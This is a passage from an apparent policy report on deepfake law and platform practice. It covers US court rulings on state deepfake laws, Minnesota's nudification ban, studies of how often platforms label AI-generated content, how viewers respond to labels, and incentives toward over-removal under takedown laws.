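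Removal is harder on sites that exist to share such images. The Act does not exempt foreign sites, but an operator with no staff or assets in the United States has little reason to fear an FTC penalty. Deleting a forum post may also leave the image online, because posts often link to files on another service.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened on three such sites after the House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. One was the anonymous forum 4chan, and the researchers withheld the names of the other two. One of the unnamed sites had over 104,000 posts in its deepfake section, more than twice as many as MrDeepfakes.

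The researchers used activity in other pornographic sections of each site to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the two events. Actual activity rose above the estimate on all three sites, and the researchers found no evidence that any site was taking images down.

The study shows that the prospect of a criminal ban and the loss of a major site did not reduce activity on these three sites. It is weaker evidence that those events caused the increase, because on one site the rise began before them, and better AI tools could have increased deepfake posts without affecting other kinds of pornography. The data end in September 2025, more than seven months before the removal duty began, so they cannot show how these sites have responded to it.

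*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the forums where people create and request these images, found that action by platforms could work but was not enough unless providers coordinated. MrDeepfakes closed because it lost a supplier, but the Act does not require companies that only supply hosting or payment services to such a site to remove images, since they do not run a forum themselves.

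## How far can US states make platforms label or remove deepfakes?

The Take It Down Act's removal duty covers only intimate images, so people who want a platform to label or remove other deepfakes have to rely mainly on state law. States have less freedom than Congress to impose such duties, because Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits both Congress and the states. It restricts laws that ban speech, especially political speech, and laws that force people to speak, which can include requiring a label.

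### How Section 230 ended California's removal duty

In September 2024 California passed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2655 imposed duties on large platforms, and AB 2839 applied mainly to people who distribute the content. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, sued within minutes of the governor signing them, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The governor had publicly denounced a video, labelled as parody, in which Kohls used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice. X and the video platform Rumble later brought their own challenges.

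AB 2655 required platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, as Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* explains. It also required them to label some deceptive election content that they could leave online. Such a law makes a platform that ignores a report liable for continuing to carry a user's video. This treats the platform as a publisher, which Section 230 forbids. Judge John Mendez agreed with the companies at a hearing in August 2025, saying that they "don't have anything to do with these videos".

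The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) permanently bars California from enforcing any part of AB 2655, including its labelling duty, against X and Rumble. The judge decided the case under Section 230, so did not rule on whether the law also violated the First Amendment. California separately agreed not to enforce it against any other online service that Section 230 protects.

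California appealed in September 2025. The companies' side filed its answer in March 2026, defending the Section 230 ruling and adding First Amendment objections. As of August 2026, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute listed no decision.

A trial judge's ruling does not bind courts in other states, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit has reached a similar result. It held that Section 230 overrides the monitoring and filtering requirement in HB 18, a Texas law meant to protect minors online. A state that orders platforms to find and block harmful posts therefore risks losing in court in Texas as well as in California.

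### Why the duty on posters failed too

Section 230 did not prevent lawsuits against Kohls under AB 2839, because it does not protect people from liability for their own posts, though the First Amendment does. AB 2839 covered realistic fake audio or video of candidates or elected officials doing or saying things they had not done or said, if it was likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. The law also covered fakes of election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received such content could sue.

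In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down on 29 August 2025. Judge Mendez found that it treated speech differently according to its topic, viewpoint and speaker. For example, a fake video of a mayor taking a bribe could break the law, but one of the mayor rescuing a drowning child could not, because it would help the mayor's campaign. Candidates could post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer, while other people generally could not.

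These distinctions triggered strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would serve that interest. Judge Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest but found that California had not chosen the least restrictive means. According to the institute, Mendez pointed to fact-checking and counter-speech as alternatives. He also found the law too vague for people to know what it banned.

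California argued that AB 2839 resembled long-accepted rules against defamation and fraud. The judge disagreed, because the law required only that harm be "reasonably likely", whereas fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie or suffered an injury. The state also pointed out that satirists could still post if they added a disclaimer. Requiring a disclaimer amounted to compelled speech, and the institute reports that the judge thought it would "kill the joke".

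A narrower law might survive, since the judge accepted the purpose of this one. It would probably have to cover deliberate falsehoods that cause actual harm, as defamation law already does. Such a law would add little to the remedies politicians already have, and most cases would end long after the election.

### Minnesota's election law is still in force

Minnesota makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake of a person without their consent within 90 days before an election, if the sharer intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. The sharer must also know, or have reason to know, that it is a deepfake. A 2024 amendment extended the ban to the periods before party nominating conventions and after absentee voting starts. It also requires state and local candidates who break the law to forfeit their nomination or office.

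Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, also challenged this law. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop enforcement while the case continued. In February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit upheld the denial of that request in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026). The court found that Kohls lacked standing, the legal right to sue, because the statute covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe and Kohls had labelled the videos as parody.

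Franson did have standing, having shared a repost by Elon Musk that did not say the Harris video was a parody. Without that label, the video arguably fell under a law that did not cover the labelled version. However, Franson had voted for the law as a legislator and had waited more than sixteen months to ask for an injunction. The court refused the injunction because of this delay and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) adds that the appeals court refused to rehear the case, which is now on hold for possible coordination with a suit by X.

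X argued that Section 230 overrides Minnesota's deepfake law. Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed that claim in December 2025 because X lacked standing, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The crime requires an intent to hurt a candidate or sway an election, and X had shown no sign of such intent. Its own filings said it largely leaves it to users to respond to deepfakes with notes and comments. Goldman's *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (2025) includes the decision in a critical survey of state internet laws.

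The ruling prevents X from challenging the law on this ground, but it also implies that Minnesota could rarely use the law against a platform that merely hosts deepfakes, so in practice the law applies mainly to the people who post them. X has since amended its complaint, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state has asked the judge to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution.

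### California's duty to pass on provenance data

California has also tried a milder approach that doesn't require platforms to judge whether a post is deceptive. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users to embed marks in the images, video and audio they generate, and to offer a free detection tool. AB 853, signed in October 2025, postponed those duties to August 2026. It also added duties, starting on 1 January 2027, for social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users.

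These platforms will have to check whether content carries provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, most likely C2PA. If the data reliably shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it, the platform must tell users that the data is available. It must also name the AI system or device, say whether there is a digital signature, and let users inspect the data. A platform must not knowingly remove the data or the signature, as far as is technically feasible.

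The ban on stripping metadata goes further than EU law, which only encourages platforms to preserve it. From the same date, AB 853 also bars sites that offer AI models for download from knowingly supplying a generator that fails to add the required marks.

This duty has a better chance in court than California's removal duty had. AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 because it made platforms liable for carrying particular videos. A platform can comply with AB 853 while carrying every video its users upload, because the law penalises it only for how it handles the attached data. The First Amendment problem is also smaller, since the law applies regardless of a video's topic or viewpoint and the platform only repeats a factual record. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court was lenient toward laws that require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information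 in their advertising.

A platform could still object that a social media post is not an advertisement, so the lenient test should not apply. It could also argue that deciding what to display beside a post is an editorial choice, and that checking every file resembles the monitoring the Fifth Circuit rejected. The comparison with Texas's HB 18 seems weak, since that law required platforms to filter out content and AB 853 does not. The editorial argument is harder to dismiss, particularly if courts come to see an AI notice as an accusation that a post is misleading.

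The limits that make AB 853 easier to defend also make it less useful against deception. A platform does not have to run a classifier, ask the uploader anything or add a notice to a file that contains no provenance data. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If courts count days and not individual posts, a year of non-compliance would cost about $1.8 million, which a large platform could easily afford.

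### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's other deepfake law applies to tools that make intimate images. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, meaning to add a realistic intimate body part that the original did not show. The ban does not apply to software that requires substantial skill from the user, which presumably exempts ordinary photo editors. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

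xAI sued five days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI's case rests on the First Amendment. Section 230 probably would not have helped xAI much, because Grok generates the images itself. A provision in the law leaves Section 230 unchanged, so the law would be hard to use against a platform whose users only post images made elsewhere.

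xAI accepts that Minnesota "likely has a compelling interest" in stopping people from making and distributing nude images of others without consent, as MPR News (2026) reports. Its objection is that the ban also covers a large amount of lawful speech. The complaint includes satirical pictures of a scantily clad Donald Trump and of Musk. News From The States describes a similar example involving bare-chested politicians, whose chests xAI says would count as an "intimate part". xAI also calculated that a company whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot.

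xAI could also object to the statute's wording. The statute has no exception for people who consent, so it appears to ban a service that lets adults alter pictures of themselves. Unlike the EU's ban, it also has no exception for a company with reasonable safeguards. A company that blocks almost every attempt might still be liable for the few that succeed, unless a court decides that the company did not "allow" them.

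Minnesota answers that its law regulates what a tool can do, not speech. The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, argues that any speech belongs to Grok's users, and that xAI cannot represent them because its own rules forbid them to nudify real people. It adds that even if the First Amendment applies, the court should use intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

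Whether a tool breaks the law depends on what the resulting picture shows, so Minnesota's claim that the law has nothing to do with content is hard to accept. Its better argument is that xAI is challenging the whole statute before anyone enforces it, and so must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The legitimate ones include applying it to sexual images of children, which the First Amendment does not protect. A court could also read the law narrowly so that it does not cover an image of a shirtless politician.

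Neither court has ruled on these arguments yet. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. In the second ruling, he found that xAI's delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" and that the public interest favoured the state (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Grok had changed in Minnesota before that ruling, so the law had some effect while it was in force.

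On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended Minnesota's law during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports. Courts normally consider an appeal's chances before granting this kind of order, so it is a bad sign for Minnesota. It is unclear which of xAI's arguments the judges found persuasive, or whether they simply thought that a delay of less than three months was excusable.

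### Could federal law replace the state rules?

The Trump administration wants to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order cannot override a state law by itself. Only an Act of Congress or a court ruling can do that. A budget bill had included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it.

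The order said the administration's proposals to Congress should leave state child-safety laws alone. Minnesota defends its nudification ban partly as protection for children, yet Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the Justice Department supported xAI in the case. An exception for child safety may therefore protect fewer state deepfake laws than its wording suggests.

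Congress is also considering a deepfake law that goes well beyond intimate images. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone an exclusive right to authorise highly realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or appearance. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that people could sue over unauthorised copies, and that platforms which knowingly hosted them and did not comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. The bill treats this as an intellectual property right, and Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, so it would not block these claims as it blocked AB 2655.

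The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June 2026, sending it towards a full Senate vote. A few senators had raised First Amendment concerns but believed they could resolve them before that vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. Those concerns are reasonable, because politicians could use a right to control realistic imitations to suppress satire unless the exceptions are strong. The bill could also override some state laws. The 2025 version would have overridden many state claims over digital copies of people, but not state laws on sexually explicit or election-related copies.

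### Post A under state law

If the mayor in Post A were seeking re-election and the fake bribe video appeared six weeks before the vote, few of these laws would help.

| Law | Who must act | Current position | Effect on Post A |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms | Blocked under Section 230; California has appealed | None |
| California AB 2839 | Mainly people who distribute election deepfakes | Struck down under the First Amendment | None |
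| California SB 942, as amended by AB 853 | AI companies and large platforms | Platform duties start on 1 January 2027 | None if the file has no provenance data |
| Minnesota election-deepfake law | People who share deepfakes with intent to affect an election | In force; challenges continue | The uploader may have committed a crime |
| Minnesota nudification law | Operators of nudification tools | Suspended during xAI's appeal | None, because the video is not intimate |

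In Minnesota, prosecutors could charge the uploader if they could identify them and prove intent to injure the mayor or influence the vote. Posting a video of a fake bribe so close to an election would be good evidence of that intent. The law would not apply if the video appeared a year before the election, outside the periods in the statute. In either case, the platform would have no duty to remove it.

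From January 2027, California would require a large platform to check the file for provenance data. The platform would find none in the screen recording. If the uploader had posted the original file with a valid C2PA record, the platform would have to tell viewers that the record existed and name the AI system that made the video.

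## How much AI-generated content do platforms label?

Large platforms label more AI-generated content than they did in 2025, but most of the deepfakes that researchers have found in posts about war, politics and similar subjects still have no label. The evidence comes from upload tests and from samples of posts already online. In an upload test, researchers post files they know are AI-generated and check whether the platform labels them. These files are the easiest for a platform to recognise because they usually still have their identifying marks. Samples also include files whose marks someone has removed, but researchers have to judge which posts are AI-generated, and they can be wrong.

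### Upload tests

In October 2025 Indicator published the results of a three-week test on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Its reporters uploaded 516 posts containing AI images and videos, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, which is hard to excuse because a company can design its platform to detect what its own generator produces. TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

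The same month, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) described a smaller test. Reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora, checked that it had a C2PA record and uploaded it to eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube showed a notice, which did not mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to open. One video is too few to compare the platforms.

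Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than in October, partly because Google's AI tools had begun to add C2PA records more consistently. The result also depended partly on which device the reporter used to upload the file.

On 21 September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ten AI tools instead of three. They asked each for a photorealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools made only one of the two, so this produced 17 files. They posted the files from an empty account on each platform and checked for labels after 24 hours. YouTube accepted only the videos, so there were 59 uploads. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61%).

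| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram's figure rose the most. In March, IPTC concluded that Instagram was not reading C2PA records. In September, Instagram labelled every file from OpenAI, Google and Grok, all of which had C2PA records, so it has probably started reading them. However, six of Instagram's 14 labels seem to have appeared only in the post's description, as did one of YouTube's five. Excluding those seven, the platforms visibly labelled 29 of the 59 uploads, or about half.

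The results for individual tools are inconsistent. TikTok says it reads C2PA, but it did not label either OpenAI file. YouTube did not label OpenAI's video, although it had labelled everything from OpenAI in March. Kling and HappyHorse wrote what appears to be the metadata field that China requires, but the platforms labelled only four of their 11 uploads. YouTube labelled a video from Luma that had no metadata, perhaps because its software recognised the visible watermark or because its classifier flagged the video.

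### Samples of posts already online

In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics searched TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health and #history. Two people independently examined the top 30 results for each search without seeing the labels or hashtags. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of the TikTok posts with AI images or video carried an AI disclosure in the first round of searches and 59% in a second round ten days later, counting official labels, hashtags and captions. Creators made all but one of these disclosures. On Instagram the researchers found only 13 different AI posts, three of them labelled.

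Only 17% of TikTok videos that mixed AI images with real footage had a label, compared with 53% of videos made entirely with AI. This is worrying because real footage can make the fake parts more convincing.

For *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (2025), Kuipers collected more than 12,000 TikTok videos and YouTube Shorts with AI-related hashtags. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, 38% of the TikTok videos and 52% of the Shorts had labels. The sample included videos that were not made with AI despite their hashtags, so these percentages don't exactly measure how often AI-generated videos are labelled. Kuipers also checked some of the videos by hand and found that many TikTok videos lacked a label that TikTok's rules required.

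Labels were much rarer on misinformation. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), fact-checkers reviewed 500 posts per platform in each of four EU countries, using a sample weighted towards widely viewed posts. The posts were from October 2025 and covered health, migration, climate change, national politics and the war in Ukraine. Only 16.5% of the false or misleading posts with AI images or video had a visible label. One unlabelled YouTube video showed an AI-generated "doctor" with a white coat and fake diplomas claiming that honey raises testosterone. It had 61,700 views, and the channel was earning money from YouTube.

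The group also reports labelling rates of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, with no labels on the other platforms. These can't be each platform's own rate, because the overall rate of 16.5% is higher than all of them. They add up to 16.7%, so they are probably each platform's contribution to the overall rate.

The largest recent sample is from late August 2026, when Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They searched for 15 words connected with the risks in the Digital Services Act, such as "war", "explosion" and "politician", and five connected with AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". They then examined 500 of the posts by hand, including 400 from the risk-related searches. Of those 400 posts, 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of these (33%) had a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the study included invented war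 footage and many fake scenes with politicians, and had a median of 160,000 views where view counts were available.

Of all the posts that the researchers judged to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered, including those from the AI-related searches, 58% had a label or another visible disclosure, such as a watermark. In the risk-related searches, the share was between 20% and 50%, depending on the platform. People who tag a video "madewithai" are open about using AI, so they are probably more likely to add a label and less likely to remove watermarks.

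### How the researchers identified deepfakes

Rijsbosch and colleagues had to turn the EU's legal definition of a deepfake into rules that three people could apply to real posts. The coders began by asking whether someone had generated the picture or manipulated it beyond standard editing. They answered yes only if they could see clear signs of this, and they counted any technique, as the Digital Services Act does. They then asked four questions about each post that passed:

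1. Does it show people, objects, places, animals or events?
2. Do these exist, or could they plausibly exist?
3. Does it look like a genuine recording?
4. Would it falsely appear authentic or truthful?

A post counted as a deepfake only if all four answers were yes. A realistic car driving along a rainbow would fail on the second question. The coders imagined a viewer with little digital experience who watches once at normal speed, and at this stage they answered yes when in doubt. They also ignored any label or watermark, because otherwise a clearly labelled fake might not have counted as deceptive, and the sample would have lost the posts that the platforms had handled well.

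Two coders reviewed each of the last 450 or so posts and initially agreed 84% of the time on whether it was a deepfake. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.68, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is respectable for such a subjective judgment. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion, but the result is based on 43 deepfakes, so a few different decisions would change it noticeably.

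The coders probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they marked as unclear or as showing no signs of manipulation had a platform's AI label. Either those labels were wrong or the platforms had information that the coders didn't. The true labelling rate could therefore be higher than 33%. It could also be lower, because people who make very convincing fakes may also remove the marks.

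The sample is also small. Even if the 43 deepfakes were selected at random, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The sample is too small to rank the platforms because each had only 11 deepfakes on average, so one more label would raise a platform's rate by about nine percentage points.

The full set of 10,722 posts is large enough to compare how common labels are across platforms, but it can't be used to measure how many are missing. Labels appeared on 34% of Instagram posts and 5% of X posts. X might label less of its AI content, or these searches might have returned less AI content from X.

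### Has labelling improved?

Indicator's two audits are the best evidence of improvement because both tested the same five platforms. Platforms also apply more of the labels themselves. AI Forensics found only one label that TikTok had applied in June 2025, whereas creators had applied only about 40% of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok in August 2026. YouTube introduced its classifier shortly before June 2026, and labels were much more common on videos uploaded after that month.

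It would be a mistake to join all the results into one trend line, though, because the researchers measured different things.

| Sample | Posts counted | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI posts in TikTok search results | 42%, then 59%, including hashtags and captions |
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI posts in Instagram search results | 23% (3 of 13) |
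| Kuipers, 2025 | All videos with AI hashtags | 38% on TikTok, 52% on YouTube |
| Science Feedback, October 2025 | Misinformation with AI images or video | 16.5% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | Deepfakes from risk-related searches | 33% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | All AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts | 58%, including visible marks in the picture |

In date order, the table's figures fall sharply in the autumn of 2025 and then partly recover, almost certainly because the studies measured different things and not because labelling itself changed that way. Science Feedback looked only at misinformation, whose makers have the most reason to avoid a label, while AI Forensics looked at all AI content and accepted a hashtag as disclosure. The upload tests aren't comparable with either study, because they measure how platforms react to files that mostly still have their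 marks.

The finding that platforms label AI-generated content least often where deception matters most is firmer, because it appears within the August 2026 sample and does not depend on comparing years. Science Feedback's low figure for misinformation also supports it.

### Why labels are missing

Some AI-generated files have no machine-readable mark. Missing marks are probably the main problem in cases of deliberate deception, such as the screen recording in Post A, but they explain few of the failures in the upload tests. In September 2026, the platforms failed to label 23 of the 59 uploads, and only five of those 23 were from Luma, the one tool that didn't add a machine-readable mark.

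The other 18 had a mark that the platform either didn't read or didn't act on. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. These failures should be the easiest to fix, because other platforms often labelled the same file.

Platforms also remove marks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, most of the original metadata was gone, although Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect the watermarks. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. If someone saves a labelled video from Instagram and uploads it to X, X may therefore have much less evidence that it is AI-generated than Instagram had. AI Forensics found one case where a creator posted an AI clip of a huge explosion on YouTube and said it was synthetic, but someone else reposted it on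 TikTok, without a label, as real footage from Iran.

Narrow rules also leave gaps, such as Instagram's exemption for still images and X's lack of a disclosure requirement. Both companies have since announced changes. In November, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X was testing automatic labels that explain why it flagged a post. On 2 December, Instagram said it would stop recommending users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Users can ask for a review if they think Instagram has made a mistake. The new penalty gives them more reason to label their posts, provided that Instagram can detect the unlabelled ones.

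Even when a platform adds a label, viewers may not see it. All the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok and X were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest were in descriptions that take one or two taps to open. Instagram's website showed no AI labels in June 2025, but it was showing them by August 2026.

Creators may also avoid labels because they fear losing viewers, even if the fear is unfounded. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which engagement fell for content labelled as AI. The evidence from real platforms is less clear. AI Forensics found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok, and Kuipers found that labelled TikToks had a higher median number of views. These results don't prove that labels are harmless, because creators who use them may differ in other ways,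 such as making better videos.

### How viewers respond to labels

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a representative sample of British adults. Half saw a text labelled as AI-generated and half saw the same text without the label. The label had few wider effects, but it made people think the text was less accurate, which is desirable only if the text is false.

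Experiments on images show the same difficulty. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, point out that an earlier study tested labels only on misleading AI images, so its results don't show how labels affect belief in other content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment that tested those other cases too. As intended, labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But they also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. People seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

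Warnings on disputed posts have a similar effect. When only some posts have a warning, people find the others more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this happens even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, so teaching the public that labels are incomplete may not help much.

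Partial labelling could therefore make an unlabelled deepfake such as Post A more believable, and Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research suggesting that it can. The overall effect depends on the share of fakes that platforms label. Suppose, for illustration, that a label reduces belief in a fake by ten percentage points, while seeing labels elsewhere raises belief in an unlabelled fake by five. If platforms label a third of the fakes, average belief does not change. If they label four-fifths, it falls by seven points. Labelling a small share of deepfakes might therefore not reduce average belief in them, even if every label reduces belief in the post that carries it.

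Different wording might make labels more effective. *Unspectacular Feed* describes research by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels saying how a post was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing them. A platform can often add a "made with AI" label automatically from a mark in the file, but someone has to check a video's claims before the platform can warn that it is misleading.

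## Do these laws make platforms remove or label too much?

Laws that punish platforms for leaving content up may also push them into removing lawful posts. The best evidence of this comes from American copyright law. The evidence from NetzDG, a 2017 German law on illegal social media posts, is mixed, and nobody has yet measured the problem under the Take It Down Act. Labelling rules can lead to a different mistake, in which a genuine photograph stays online with a notice that makes people doubt it.

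### When removal is the cheaper mistake

The legal scholar Jack Balkin calls it "collateral censorship" when companies remove lawful speech to avoid liability. Griffin's *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech* summarises the argument that an intermediary liable for what its users say has an incentive to remove too much. The intermediary is liable if it leaves up an illegal post, while removing a lawful one mostly harms the user.

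Under the Take It Down Act, a platform that ignores a valid removal request risks a penalty of up to $53,088, but one that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable. Suppose that wrongly removing a post costs the platform $1, and that the FTC imposes the full penalty for 1 in 100 of the valid requests that platforms ignore. Ignoring a valid request then costs $531 on average. If *p* is the chance that a request is valid, leaving the post up costs an average of $531 × *p*, and removing it costs an average of $1 − *p*. Removal is cheaper whenever *p* is above about 0.2%, so a platform that cared only about money would remove the post even if it thought that 99 out of 100 such requests were invalid.

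If the FTC punishes only 1 failure in a million, ignoring a valid request costs the platform about five cents on average. Removing an image then makes financial sense only when the request is at least 95% likely to be valid, so the same platform would leave up an image that was 90% likely to be an intimate deepfake.

| Chance of punishment for ignoring a valid request | Cost of a wrongful removal | Removal pays if the chance that the request is valid is above |
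|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | $50 | 8.6% |
| 1 in 53,088 | $1 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | $1 | 95% |

The same legal text can therefore produce over-removal or neglect, depending on how it is enforced.

A platform could also pay someone to review the post, but if a review costs $2 and a wrongful removal costs only $1, the review is never worth the money. Suppose the mayor in Post A sent an intimate-image request about the fake bribe video. A reviewer would see that nobody in it was naked, but under strict enforcement, removing it unwatched would still be cheapest. If a wrongful removal cost $50, perhaps because angry creators left and took their audiences with them, a $2 review would be worth the money for all but the clearest requests.

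How much a company removes depends on the risk of enforcement it perceives. The FTC has promised vigorous enforcement but has not announced a case. A large American company may behave as if the risk were 1 in 100, while an anonymous forum abroad behaves as if it were zero. Lawful nude images could then disappear from the large company's service while intimate deepfakes stay up on the forum. Responses can also differ within a single company. In the 2024 experiment, X acted on copyright complaints about fake nudes but ignored complaints about consent.

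### Copyright notices

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a hosting company from claims over its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a notice from the copyright owner. Without that protection, the company can owe up to $150,000 per work, and the owner can sue without waiting for a regulator. Someone who knowingly sends a false notice owes only the losses the other side can prove. Hosting companies therefore have a very strong incentive to remove material when they receive a notice.

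For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield interviewed or surveyed nearly three dozen online services and senders of takedown notices. Most of the services said they removed material when they were unsure about a claim, and four removed everything they received a notice about. One service described rejecting a doubtful notice as "betting the company". Nearly every service had stories of people misusing the process to harass competitors or silence critics.

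The researchers and a team of law students also read a random sample of 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's web search over six months. Nearly 30% of the sampled requests were of doubtful validity. In about 4%, the material targeted for removal did not match the copyrighted work. About 7% raised a question of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism.

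In a separate sample from Google's image search, the share of requests that raised serious doubts was higher, at 70%. One person had sent 53% of all the requests in the sample, and all of those were probably invalid. About 36% of the remaining requests were also doubtful.

These figures count doubtful requests, some of which services may have rejected, so they don't measure wrongful removals. Together with the interviews, though, they are convincing evidence that copyright law leads services to remove a good deal of material they should have left up. Google helped fund the study but did not review its methods or results before publication.

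Requests under the Take It Down Act will probably resemble the image-search sample more than the web-search one, because individuals will send many of them. Several services told Urban and colleagues that first-time and occasional senders were the most likely to send a bad notice. Moderators can recognise nudity more easily than fair use, which should make some false requests easier to reject, but they can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented.

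### Did NetzDG cause over-removal?

NetzDG required platforms with at least two million users in Germany to remove "manifestly illegal" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and other illegal posts generally within a week. The maximum fine was €50 million. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, pointed out that platforms faced no legal consequences for removing more than the law required.

Echikson and Knodt (2018), in *Germany's NetzDG*, found that the hasty deletions critics expected had not happened in the law's first six months. Facebook removed 21.2% of the items in NetzDG complaints and Twitter removed 10.8%. Google and Twitter had not changed their behaviour much.

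A low removal rate shows that a platform rejects some complaints, but not that its removals were correct. Facebook acted on 362 of 1,704 reported items. All 362 removals could have been correct, but if only 100 of the reported items were illegal, at least 262 removals were mistakes. Facebook also made the NetzDG form hard to use and preferred to remove posts under its own rules, so the figures leave out many removals that the law may have encouraged. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, concluded that the platforms' reports were unsuitable as a basis for developing NetzDG or similar laws.

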